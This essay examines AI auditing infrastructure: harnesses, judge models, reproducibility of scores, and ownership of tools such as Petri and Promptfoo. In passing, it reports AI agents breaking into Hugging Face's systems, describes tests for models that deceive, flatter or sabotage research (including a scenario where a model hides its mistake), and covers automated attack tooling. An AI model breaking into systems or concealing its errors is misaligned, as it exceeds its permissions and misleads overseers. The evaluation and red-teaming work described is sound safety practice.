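# Should AI Auditing Infrastructure Be Open Source, Hosted or Government Run?

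## What is AI auditing infrastructure, and who can own it?

In an AI audit, a qualified party systematically examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to check whether claims about the system are true and whether it meets some standard. Developers test their own models before release, but governments, insurers and business customers increasingly want outsiders to test them too. Non-profit research groups, companies, university laboratories and government institutes now do this work.

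These auditors rarely own everything they use. The testing software may come from a developer, the questions from a university and the computers from a cloud provider, while the model usually runs on the audited company's machines. Auditing infrastructure consists of the software, test items, scorers, computing power and model access that an evaluation runs on, along with the funding and agreements that support them. Auditors can get it as open-source code, buy it as a hosted service or rely on a government to run it. The choice helps determine who can repeat an audit, read the test questions or stop the work.

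### Outside audits and a developer's own tests

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide auditing into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it spent on training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a model or of the organisation that operates it. The audits they propose for the most capable models do both, and auditors would have access to non-public material, including the model's internals, training records, governance documents and interviews with staff.

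A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor the customer of the model it assesses. The AI Now Institute calls a company's checks on its own products first-party audits, and audits by contracted vendors second-party audits. The distinctions are less clear in practice. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) accepts a company's own staff as auditors if they are separate from the team that built the system. Brundage and colleagues do not rule out auditors paid by the companies they audit, but they want the payments disclosed and urge a search for other ways to fund audits.

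Developers know their systems better than outsiders do, but they also want to release them, so their safety teams can come under pressure to sign off early. Outsiders have found problems that developers missed. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, sorts assessments by scope and independence, and argues that each kind involves a tradeoff between access and credibility.

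Some outside assessments need little infrastructure. Buck, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it analysed evidence that the company had already gathered. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek generated new facts, and that kind of work needs the infrastructure described below.

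### The parts of an evaluation

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark, which defines what to measure, from a harness, which does the measuring. A benchmark consists of test items (questions or tasks), usually with reference answers and a scoring rule. The harness is the software that sends those items to a model, collects the answers and records the scores. The term "harness" comes from software testing (*What makes a harness a harness*, 2026).

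A scaffold, by contrast, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act. Many writers on AI agents also call this a harness, which hides the fact that the scaffold is part of what the auditor is testing. Changing the scaffold can change a score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. An auditor who builds a weak scaffold will underrate the model, but one who borrows the developer's scaffold depends on the developer to supply it.

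Scorers grade a model's answers. The simplest ones compare the text of an answer with a reference answer. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, a documentation page for its evaluation software, lists exact and fuzzy matching among the ready-made scorers. Open-ended answers have to be read to be graded, and auditors often use a judge model, which is an AI model that grades another model's work. Of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined, 91.2% could load reference answers and 61.4% could set up a judge model.

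An audit uses computing power in several places. A laptop can run a simple harness, but agent tests also need sandboxes, which are isolated machines where the model's actions can do no harm. The model itself needs specialised chips, and for a closed model these belong to the developer or its cloud provider.

Model access comes in two main kinds. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its internal workings, including the numerical activity inside the network as it produces an answer. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an evaluator with only black-box access cannot rigorously assess many properties that matter for safety, even with full control over the test's design. Outsiders use most closed models through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model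 that stays on its developer's computers. An ordinary API gives only black-box access.

The last components are the logs, which record every prompt, answer, tool call and score, and the published results, which are usually all the public sees.

### One prompt from start to score

Suppose an auditor wants to put a short chemistry question, with a one-word answer, to a closed model.

1. **The auditor's machine.** The harness loads the question and the answer key. If the auditor wrote them and kept them there, nobody else has seen them. If they come from a public benchmark, anybody may have, including the people who assembled the model's training data.

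2. **Building the prompt.** The harness places the question in a template and adds instructions and settings, such as a limit on the length of the answer. The auditor controls this text, within what the API permits. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents on particle-physics work, records the mode of access for each run because different modes expose different settings. Where a hosted service runs the harness, the operator of that service can read and alter the prompt too.

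3. **Through the API.** Encryption protects the question on its way across the network. It ends at the developer's side (or that of the cloud company serving the model), where the question arrives as readable text with a key that identifies the auditor's account. From this point the developer is technically able to read it, store it and work out that it belongs to a test.

4. **The developer's machines.** The developer can add instructions or filters of its own, and it decides which version of the model answers. An auditor with black-box access has little means of checking. The researchers behind *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a large evaluation of AI agents, found that some model names pointed to previews or aliases and not to fixed versions, so they reported the exact name and the dates of the runs.

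5. **The answer, and perhaps another round.** For a chemistry question the model's reply simply returns to the harness. An agent may instead ask to run a program. The scaffold then runs it in a sandbox and sends the output back through the API, again and again until the task ends, by which time the developer has received most of the transcript. The owner of the sandbox may be yet another company; the Harbor researchers used one called Daytona.

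6. **Scoring.** A text comparison on the auditor's machine reveals nothing to anyone. A judge model on someone else's computers is different, because the harness sends it the question, the answer and often the marking guide. If the judge belongs to the company under audit, that company receives the marking guide as well, and could in principle influence the marks.

7. **The record.** The harness writes a log and adds up the scores. The auditor can edit both, and readers have no way to notice unless they can see the logs or repeat the test. The contract may also limit what the auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

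Some models, however, have weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) that are free to download. An auditor can run such a model, fix its version and look inside it without sending prompts to anyone outside, but it has to find its own chips to do so.

### Three labels that answer different questions

An auditing tool can be open source, hosted and government run at once, although people tend to talk about these as rival options. "Open source" describes a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and redistribute the code. "Hosted" means that a provider runs the system on its own computers and users reach it over a network. "Government run" describes who governs the system and pays for it. For example, a ministry could publish the code of its testing service under such a licence and also run a copy for auditors who would rather not install anything.

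Combinations of this kind already exist. Harvard's Transparency Hub, which collects and stores policy documents for researchers, began as a hosted tool. The Applied Social Media Lab's *transparency hub is now open source* (2026) announced that outsiders could inspect the code and run their own copies. Companies mix the labels too. Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri as open source, and Promptfoo, a program for testing AI applications, has been available both as free code and as a paid hosted product.

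The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs tests itself. Its AITE programme uses data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Another programme, ARIA, tests applications that NIST can access through an API (NIST, 2025), so a government-run test can still depend on somebody else's computers.

| System | What outsiders can read or reuse | Who operates it | Who governs it and pays |
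|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (evaluation software) | All the code, as open source | Each auditor, on machines of its choice | UK government |
| Promptfoo (application tests) | The core code, as open source | The user, or the company as a host | A private company |
| Harbor (agent tests) | The harness, as open source | Researchers, with outside sandboxes and developers' APIs | Researchers, with API grants from the developers under test |
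| AILuminate (safety benchmark) | A sample of the prompts | MLCommons | MLCommons, an industry consortium |
| ARIA (application tests) | The evaluation plan | NIST, through API access to each application | US government |
| AITE (model tests) | Not the test data | NIST | US government |
| Transparency Hub (document archive) | All the code, as open source | The Harvard lab, or anyone who installs a copy | The Harvard lab |

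The last column needs the most care. In the Harbor evaluation, the developers of the tested models also supplied the API credits used to test them. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but Adan and colleagues treat such credits as only partial control because a provider can withdraw them at will. They separate design authority, the power to decide what a test measures and how, from infrastructure authority, the power over the computers, data, money and model access behind it. Different parties often hold the two, even among governments. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by an international network of government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the published record does not show Kenya running a model.

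Adan and colleagues examined that exercise, two earlier ones and twelve African evaluation projects, and found that evaluators with only design authority were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition, which requires an independent evaluator to be able to repeat its tests and sustain them over time. The definition is still sensible for an auditor, because audit findings go out of date with the next release.

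### What auditors had to work with, and what has come since

The broadest survey of auditors' tools is by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and campaign groups. They also built a catalogue of tools, which they defined broadly enough to include checklists and statements of principle. They started in August 2022 with 148 tools from academic papers, news articles, official reports and existing lists, then widened the search until September 2023. The 2024 version of the study lists 390 tools and the final 2025 version lists 435. The counts below come from the 2024 version.

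Practitioners valued open tools chiefly because other people could inspect the method and repeat the work. Open tools also let them gather evidence without the audited company's permission. Some used Selenium, a free program that automates a web browser, to pose as ordinary users of a platform and record what it showed them. Of the tools for collecting data this way, 73.8% were open source, compared with 25% of the tools for controlled access to a company's own data or models. For-profit firms had built three quarters of the controlled-access tools. Several interviewees distrusted controlled access because companies often ask what an auditor intends to study before granting it.

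Open tools also had drawbacks. A journalist described custom data-gathering programs that broke all the time, and a government auditor described having to find and combine separate open-source tools, which takes expertise. Of the tools in the catalogue, 77.9% were free and open source, but that figure probably overstates the share of all tools that are open, because a company's private tools appear in a public search only if the company advertises them.

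Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit into seven stages and found that tools were concentrated in two of them, with 184 for setting standards and 116 for analysing performance. Another 43 helped auditors discover harms and 42 helped them collect data. Only 13 supported advocacy after an audit, 12 gave controlled access to models and data, and 2 helped communicate results. The searches were in English and the interviews all took place in North America and Europe, so tools from elsewhere are largely missing.

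The catalogue was completed before Inspect or Petri existed, and much more software for testing language models has appeared since. Zhao and colleagues found their 57 harnesses by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for active, popular projects. These were strong at running fixed sets of questions but weak at reporting results. Fewer than half could build a dashboard of results, and only 22.8% could express the uncertainty around a score. Of the 16,560 user problem reports the researchers classified, 41.4% concerned the stage at which a harness connects to outside models, data and judges, where much of what an auditor needs belongs to someone else. Overall, however, missing features and poor documentation caused more of the problems than changes or outages in outside services.

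Official bodies have also published guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sets out draft practices for testing language models, on which CAISI sought public comment until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is aimed particularly at third-party evaluators. It recommends starting from public benchmarks and checking any automated scorer against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, and it mostly refers readers to other documents for tests of agents.

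Help with the neglected stages has come more slowly. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper based on the same kind of evidence (35 interviews and a catalogue of more than 400 tools), also argues that tools neglect harms discovery, communication and advocacy. It criticises evaluation as well, because many tests use a single language. When the researchers built benchmarks in six languages, the models' performance varied significantly by language.

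## Can an outsider reproduce an audit's results?

An outsider who doubts an audit's score can do three different things, and people tend to call all of them "reproducing the result".

An outsider's easiest check is to rerun the auditor's code on the model's original answers. If the score matches, the auditor at least applied its own marking scheme correctly. A stronger check is to repeat the test by putting the same questions to the same model with the same settings and collecting fresh answers. This can show that the first score was partly luck, or that it depended on a setting nobody wrote down. The outsider can also test the same claim by another method, for example with newly written questions or with human experts in place of a judge model. Agreement between two methods is better evidence than agreement between two runs of one method, since a badly worded question distorts every run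 that uses it. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because any difference between the methods could be the cause.

### What has to stay the same

| Component | To rerun the code | To repeat the test | To use another method | What open code supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness and scorer, exact version | Needed | Needed | Not needed | All of it |
| The model's saved answers | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Nothing, unless the auditor releases its logs |
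| Test items and answer key | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Only what the auditor publishes |
| Prompts and sampling settings | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | All of it, if the auditor publishes the run's configuration |
| Scaffold | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | All of it, unless the scaffold is a developer's product |
| Judge model, exact version | Needed, if a judge did the marking | Needed, if a judge did the marking | Not needed | The judge's name, but not the judge |
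| Tested model, exact version | Not needed | Needed | Needed | The model's name, but not the model |

Sampling settings control how a model picks each next word. The best known, temperature, sets how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance, partly because providers process many customers' requests in batches. Two providers may also serve the same model with different input length limits, or with its weights stored at different levels of precision.

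Evaluation code also changes, but an open repository keeps the old versions. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) gives the exact version of the public harness it used and the number of patches made to it (18). But the model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had no dated snapshot (a version that the provider keeps fixed). The runs took place on different days, so an unannounced change to the model could have affected the comparison.

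A developer can also withdraw a closed model. After that, nobody can repeat the test, and the only check left is to rerun the scoring on the model's original answers, if the auditor kept them and any judge model is still available. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy.

### How far apart two honest runs can be

Suppose a model passes 160 of the 200 items in an audit, or 80%. Those items are a sample of all the questions the auditor might have asked, so the score has a standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's score typically lies from the score on all of them. For a pass rate *p* on *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74.5% to 85.5%.

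If a second auditor draws 200 other items of the same kind, both scores have this error, and the standard error of their difference is 4 points. Even if both auditors are honest and the model is unchanged, their scores would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time and by more than 8 points about one time in twenty.

A repeat on the same 200 items usually varies less, because only the model's inconsistency can change the score. If the model always passes the same 160 items and always fails the other 40, every repeat gives exactly 80%. If it always passes 140, always fails 20 and has an even chance on the remaining 40, the standard error of a single run is about 1.6 points. Closely matching repeats are therefore weak evidence that the score would be similar on other items. The Network recommends several trials per item, which measure the model's inconsistency, but only adding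 items reduces the error from the choice of items, and halving that error takes four times as many.

Canada's AI Safety Institute gives a similar example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of ISED, the country's industry department. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct may be no better. But if both models answered the same 100 questions, a reader with the question-by-question results can compare them directly and may find a real difference despite the overlapping intervals.

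### When the scaffold matters more than chance

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. A model earns credit for each level it clears, and the amount depends on how its number of moves compares with a human baseline. The benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, tests models in two setups. The Standard setup is the same for every company's model. It keeps a text record of the game and the model's visible replies, discards the model's private reasoning after each move, and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter setup uses each company's own features to preserve that reasoning and summarise old turns. ARC Prize calls both setups harnesses, although they differ in their scaffolds.

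In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on the benchmark. That run used the adapted setup. On the standard setup the model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. The same page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 slightly behind Astra, at 97.72%, but Mowshowitz gives its score on the standard setup as 79%, which is higher than Astra's.

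Luck is unlikely to explain gaps this large. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the previous Astra model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. News outlets then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the Standard setup. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW later admitted that it had made this comparison.

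OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Retaining the model's reasoning and summarising old turns raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize replied that a single setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI stood to gain from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests in September confirmed that the effect was large, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do needs something like OpenAI's setup, while the standard one suits comparisons between companies.

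Lencevicius tried to find out which differences mattered. In the first experiment, a low-cost OpenAI model had to use a fact from earlier in a task. With the full history, it succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes. When the scaffold dropped the turn containing the fact and the model could not look it up again, it succeeded in 15 of 200, close to the rate expected from guessing among the ten options. When the turn was dropped but the model could look the fact up, it succeeded in all 200.

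The second experiment switched Gemini 3.8 Flash from one ARC-AGI-3 setup to the other, one change at a time, on four games chosen because the gap between the setups was large. The average score started at 9. It rose to 63 when the scaffold summarised old turns instead of dropping them, fell to 36 when a sentence inviting the model to write notes to itself was removed, and reached 72 when the scaffold also sent back the model's earlier reasoning. These differences are rough, because each average uses one run per game, and two runs of one game with an identical setup differed by 40 points. Still, a single sentence in the prompt may have been worth more than 20 points, and few reports would include that detail.

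ARC Prize's open code made this experiment possible, and the model calls cost about $508. The adapted setup is harder for outsiders to check because it relies on features that the model's provider operates, and they can repeat a run only while the provider keeps offering those features. For Astra, even ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, so its logs are missing part of what shaped the model's moves.

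### What published results leave out

Evaluators rarely publish enough detail for an outsider to repeat their tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked for the minimum information needed to repeat the test: the temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for agent tests. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and no agent result included the evaluation plan or run limits.

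On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none. The median benchmark's own documentation covered only 10.7% of the fields the researchers looked for.

The database draws on automatic converters and leaderboards, so some testers may have recorded settings that never reached it. But the minimum leaves out random seeds and hardware, so a result that meets it may still be impossible to repeat.

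For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. In 181 cases several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold ignores sampling error, which would make two separate samples of 200 items differ by more than 5 points about one time in five if the true pass rate were 80%. The observed share is much higher, and given the ARC-AGI-3 results, differences in setup are the likely cause.

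### What official guidance asks evaluators to share

Governments in the Network agreed in early 2026 that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable", according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not agreed on what evaluators should share and what they should keep back.

The Network's July 2026 guidance is mostly about the records evaluators should keep: full logs of the tested model and any judge model, the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. These records help an outsider only if the evaluator shares them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that the guidance excludes agent tests, where the scaffold matters most.

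ISED's text asks evaluators to publish, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. If a judge model did the marking, they should also report its version and prompt. Evaluators may withhold datasets with dangerous content, techniques for breaking a model's safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. If they withhold a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

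How much to withhold depends on the reader. The Canadian institute would let trusted bodies, such as other government institutes, see more than the public, and it accepts that developers may need detailed findings to fix their models. Sharing those findings is in tension with its advice on contamination, because a developer that receives the exact prompts its model failed on can train on them as well as repair the underlying fault, and the evaluator then has to write new ones. The institute thinks the risk of contamination falls substantially only if the evaluator withholds a large proportion of the test set, but it does not specify how much.

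Evaluators outside government disagree about this too. An initiative called Evals-Consensus sought common ground through the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. It planned to consult people from government, industry, universities and evaluation practice, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), and had issued its guidance by the time of the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). A 2026 Delphi study with 121 participants, apparently the same exercise, reached agreement on 27 of 32 proposed practices. The use of hold-out data was among the contested ones, since each item an evaluator holds back protects the test but also makes it harder for others to repeat.

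### Checking a test that nobody outside may run

Some testers, such as NIST in its AITE programme, have to keep their test items secret for the test to work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons runs its AILuminate benchmark privately, with reserve sets of prompts that it can rotate in. Outsiders cannot repeat such a test in full, so they need some other reason to believe the score.

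The best substitute is a second tester who is allowed to see the hidden items. ISED considers the Network's members well suited to keeping held-out data and running tests on it, and any two of them could check each other's results. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hand the tests they now use only internally to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the scores but not the items. A second tester who reuses the first one's harness will repeat its bugs, so writing a new one from the documented method is better. Sharing the items with more testers also makes a leak more likely.

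A signed log costs less. The tester computes a hash of the complete log, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character, then signs the hash with a private key and publishes it while keeping the log secret. In a dispute, a regulator or an expert whom both sides accept can read the log, rerun the scoring and confirm that the file matches the published hash. A match proves that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, but not that the log was truthful in the first place or that the developer really served the model it named. Hardware attestation can supply part of the evidence about which model was served.

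A signature also doesn't reveal runs that a tester left out. Someone could run a test ten times and sign only the most favorable log. To guard against this, testers can fix the number of runs and the scoring rules in advance and publish a dated copy, or its hash. The Network considers this preregistration best practice. Manifund's *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal, proposes a tool to prove that a tester set its criteria before getting its results, but at the time the project had only just begun talks about a pilot.

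Lencevicius's study illustrates what preregistration can achieve. The plan was fixed before the first paid run, and the paper lists every later change. One change, made after some results were known, replaced a run that had scored 71 with one that scored 18. This raised the share of the ARC-AGI-3 gap attributed to replayed reasoning from 35% to 57% and changed which of two registered predictions held. Because the paper records the change, readers can calculate the share with either run. They cannot rerun two of the analyses, which depend on raw transcripts that are not public.

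Testers can also publish a sample of the hidden items, which is most useful if someone else picks the sample at random. If 5% of the items have a wrong answer key, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. Outsiders can run the model on the same 50 items and compare the result with the official score. But at a pass rate of 80%, a score on 50 items has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the comparison would reveal only a gross misstatement.

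A sample that the tester chose may differ from the hidden set in ways outsiders cannot see. On the Standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses games that ARC Prize keeps private. The public games may be easier, or the model may have been trained on them, and nobody without the hidden games can tell which.

All of these checks require a published score. Google DeepMind staff wrote that in one trial, the company could not see the evaluator's prompts. The partners published their method, but MINT Research found that they never released a score for the model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

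## Does it matter who owns the auditor's tools?

When outsiders cannot repeat a test, they have to trust the people who ran it, and those people often use tools that someone else owns. That owner may be the company under audit, one of its competitors, a vendor that sells to both, or a government. The owner could influence an audit by choosing the default scenarios, supplying the judge model, setting the terms of use, looking at customers' results, or ending support.

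An open-source licence gives auditors some protection from the owner's influence because it lets them fork the code (copy it and develop the copy without the owner). How much that helps depends on the kind of influence.

### What the right to fork protects

Defaults matter because few users change them all. A testing tool comes with ready-made scenarios, prompts and limits on how long a model may work. An owner whose model did badly in long conversations could make the default conversations short. If the code is open, anyone can find this and change it. But an auditor who changes the defaults can no longer compare scores with those who kept them, so the owner of a popular tool keeps much of its influence. Even a small choice can affect results, as the one-sentence change in Lencevicius's experiment suggested.

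A fork gives less control over the judge model. The licence covers the judge's instructions and the code that calls it, but the judge may be a closed model that its developer can change or withdraw. An auditor can switch to a judge with downloadable weights and check it against human markers, but the new scores may not match the old ones.

Judging can be poor without anyone intending it. Adan and colleagues point out that automated judging was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the joint test for which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks. The Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the institutes that led the exercise owned the scoring tools. The published records don't show that this division of work caused the errors.

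An auditor is subject to terms of use from several owners. An owner generally cannot take back the licence on code it has already released, though it can put later versions under stricter terms. The harness's licence does not bind the company whose model is being tested, and that company's API terms may forbid the tests an auditor wants to run. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

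If a tool's owner hosts it as a service, the owner can learn which models its customers test and which weaknesses they find. An auditor can avoid this by running a private copy on its own machines, as long as the code sends no usage reports to the owner (which anyone can check if the code is open) and the judge doesn't run on the owner's servers.

If the owner ends support, auditors can still legally use a fork of the tool, but the fork doesn't come with anyone to maintain it. AI developers keep changing their APIs, so a harness that nobody updates soon fails to connect to new models.

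### The AEF-1 standard

An auditor that owns excellent tools can still lack the time or freedom to use them properly. *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025), by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, sets out what an outside evaluator needs. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published it. Transluce's launch notice for the network, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, among others, so the standard largely reflects what evaluators want from developers.

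Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions:

- **Access.** The evaluator can at least send the model any query it chooses, and ideally can examine the model's internals.
- **Resources.** It has enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results, and enough time to be thorough.
- **Analytic freedom.** It decides the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results.
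- **Disclosure.** It is open about its methods.

An evaluator could satisfy all of these with borrowed tools, as long as the lender did not interfere. Adan and colleagues object that the standard covers only one evaluation at a time and assumes the evaluator already has access. It can't show whether the same evaluator could evaluate the next model, a question their own framework, PAAI, also covers.

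They checked eight evaluations that had an African evaluator against AEF-1, and none documented all of its conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would. Money, not a provider's terms, limited the two of the eight that came closest.

### Petri leaves a lab and Promptfoo joins one

Petri is a set of open-source tests for undesirable behaviour, such as deception, flattery or helping with harmful requests. Anthropic launched it in October 2025. An auditor model simulates a situation and converses with the target model, which is the one being tested. A judge model then scores the transcript.

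For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model hides its mistakes. The auditor could play a manager who asks the target to process some accounts, arrange for an error to come to light, and then ask whether everything went well. The target answers as it would to a real user. The judge reads the whole exchange and rates how deceptive the target was. Running many scenarios is easy because the researcher only has to describe the situation, and the auditor and judge models run the test. The result therefore depends on those two models as well as the target.

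Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic was selling models while developing a tool that a government used to test models. In May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. Anthropic said it wanted to keep Petri independent of any AI lab so that people would regard the results as neutral.

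The third version of Petri, released at the same time, makes that independence easier to use. It separates the auditor from the target so that users can adjust each on its own, and it adds Bloom, another Anthropic tool, for closer study of a single behaviour. (It also has an add-on that makes the scenarios more realistic.)

Meridian now decides which scenarios and judging instructions come with Petri. Anyone who picks a closed model as auditor or judge still depends on its developer, so the transfer does not make the models neutral. It also leaves open who pays Meridian's staff. Meridian's tools also include Scout and Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software. Labs, researchers and governments therefore share several tools from one small part of the nonprofit sector, and problems there would affect many of them at once.

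Promptfoo went the other way when OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026. Ian Webster started it as a spare-time project while he was an engineer at the chat company Discord, and later founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo. The software attacks a customer's AI application through its chat window or API, records which attacks succeed and uses them to design new ones. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 staff and that 130,000 developers used the software each month.

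OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders promised to continue supporting a range of model providers. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence. The article notes that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, so some of OpenAI's rivals relied on a tool that OpenAI was about to own.

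The licence protects these users against the most obvious abuse. If OpenAI deleted a test that embarrassed its models, the change would show in the public code and anyone could restore the test. Slow neglect would be harder to prove. OpenAI might add new attacks to Frontier first, or take longer to support a rival's latest model. Outsiders can watch for both by comparing the open edition with the paid one and tracking how soon the tool supports each provider's new models.

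A fork would be possible but expensive. The Next Web reports that more than 248 people have contributed to the code, but the company had also raised about $23.4 million to pay for its work. Volunteers who wanted to continue without OpenAI would need to replace at least some of the company's engineers.

### The case for paying a vendor

Ojewale and colleagues heard mostly about practical problems with open tools. A commercial host repairs tools and fits them together for its customers. It can spread the cost of engineers, security specialists and spare machines over many customers, fix a broken connection once for all of them, and offer a web page to people who cannot install software. Promptfoo's business customers included retailers, banks and telephone companies, few of which would want to build their own attack software.

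Vendors also offer this to governments. The data company Scale AI agreed to test models for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities. Developers of any size could use the service. Scale AI has an interest in selling the service, but its point about cost is reasonable, particularly for a government that tests models only occasionally.

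The same agreement let developers choose whether to share their results with the institute. That may have encouraged some to take part, since they could keep a bad result from the government. It also makes the shared results a poor guide to the rest. If ten developers take the test and the four with the worst scores withhold them, the government sees only the six best results, which make the field look better than it is. Good staff and reliable servers don't fix this, because the customer is buying a test whose results it can withhold.

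A vendor that earns much of its income from AI labs has further reasons to avoid upsetting them. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so losing one as a customer could hurt the vendor, which may also need that company's permission to test future models. The vendor can keep a customer happy without falsifying anything, by choosing a milder headline, delaying publication or leaving out a test the customer objects to.

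Vendors with customers in many industries depend less on the companies they test. Promptfoo looked fairly safe because it had clients in retail, telecoms, finance and media, but then one of the labs agreed to buy it. An auditor who signs a long contract with a vendor should therefore ask what happens if the vendor is sold, as well as what share of its income comes from the companies it tests. It would help if the contract gave the auditor the right to export all test data and logs, and to leave without penalty if a tested company becomes the owner.

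### Auditing on the lab's own premises

Some of the deepest outside assessments use few tools that the auditor owns. METR took part in two of them. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The details of staffing and interviews at Anthropic come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

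| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people |
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | Just over eleven weeks |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages to each other, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and about 15 interviews |
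| Payment | None, but about $400,000 in API credits | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
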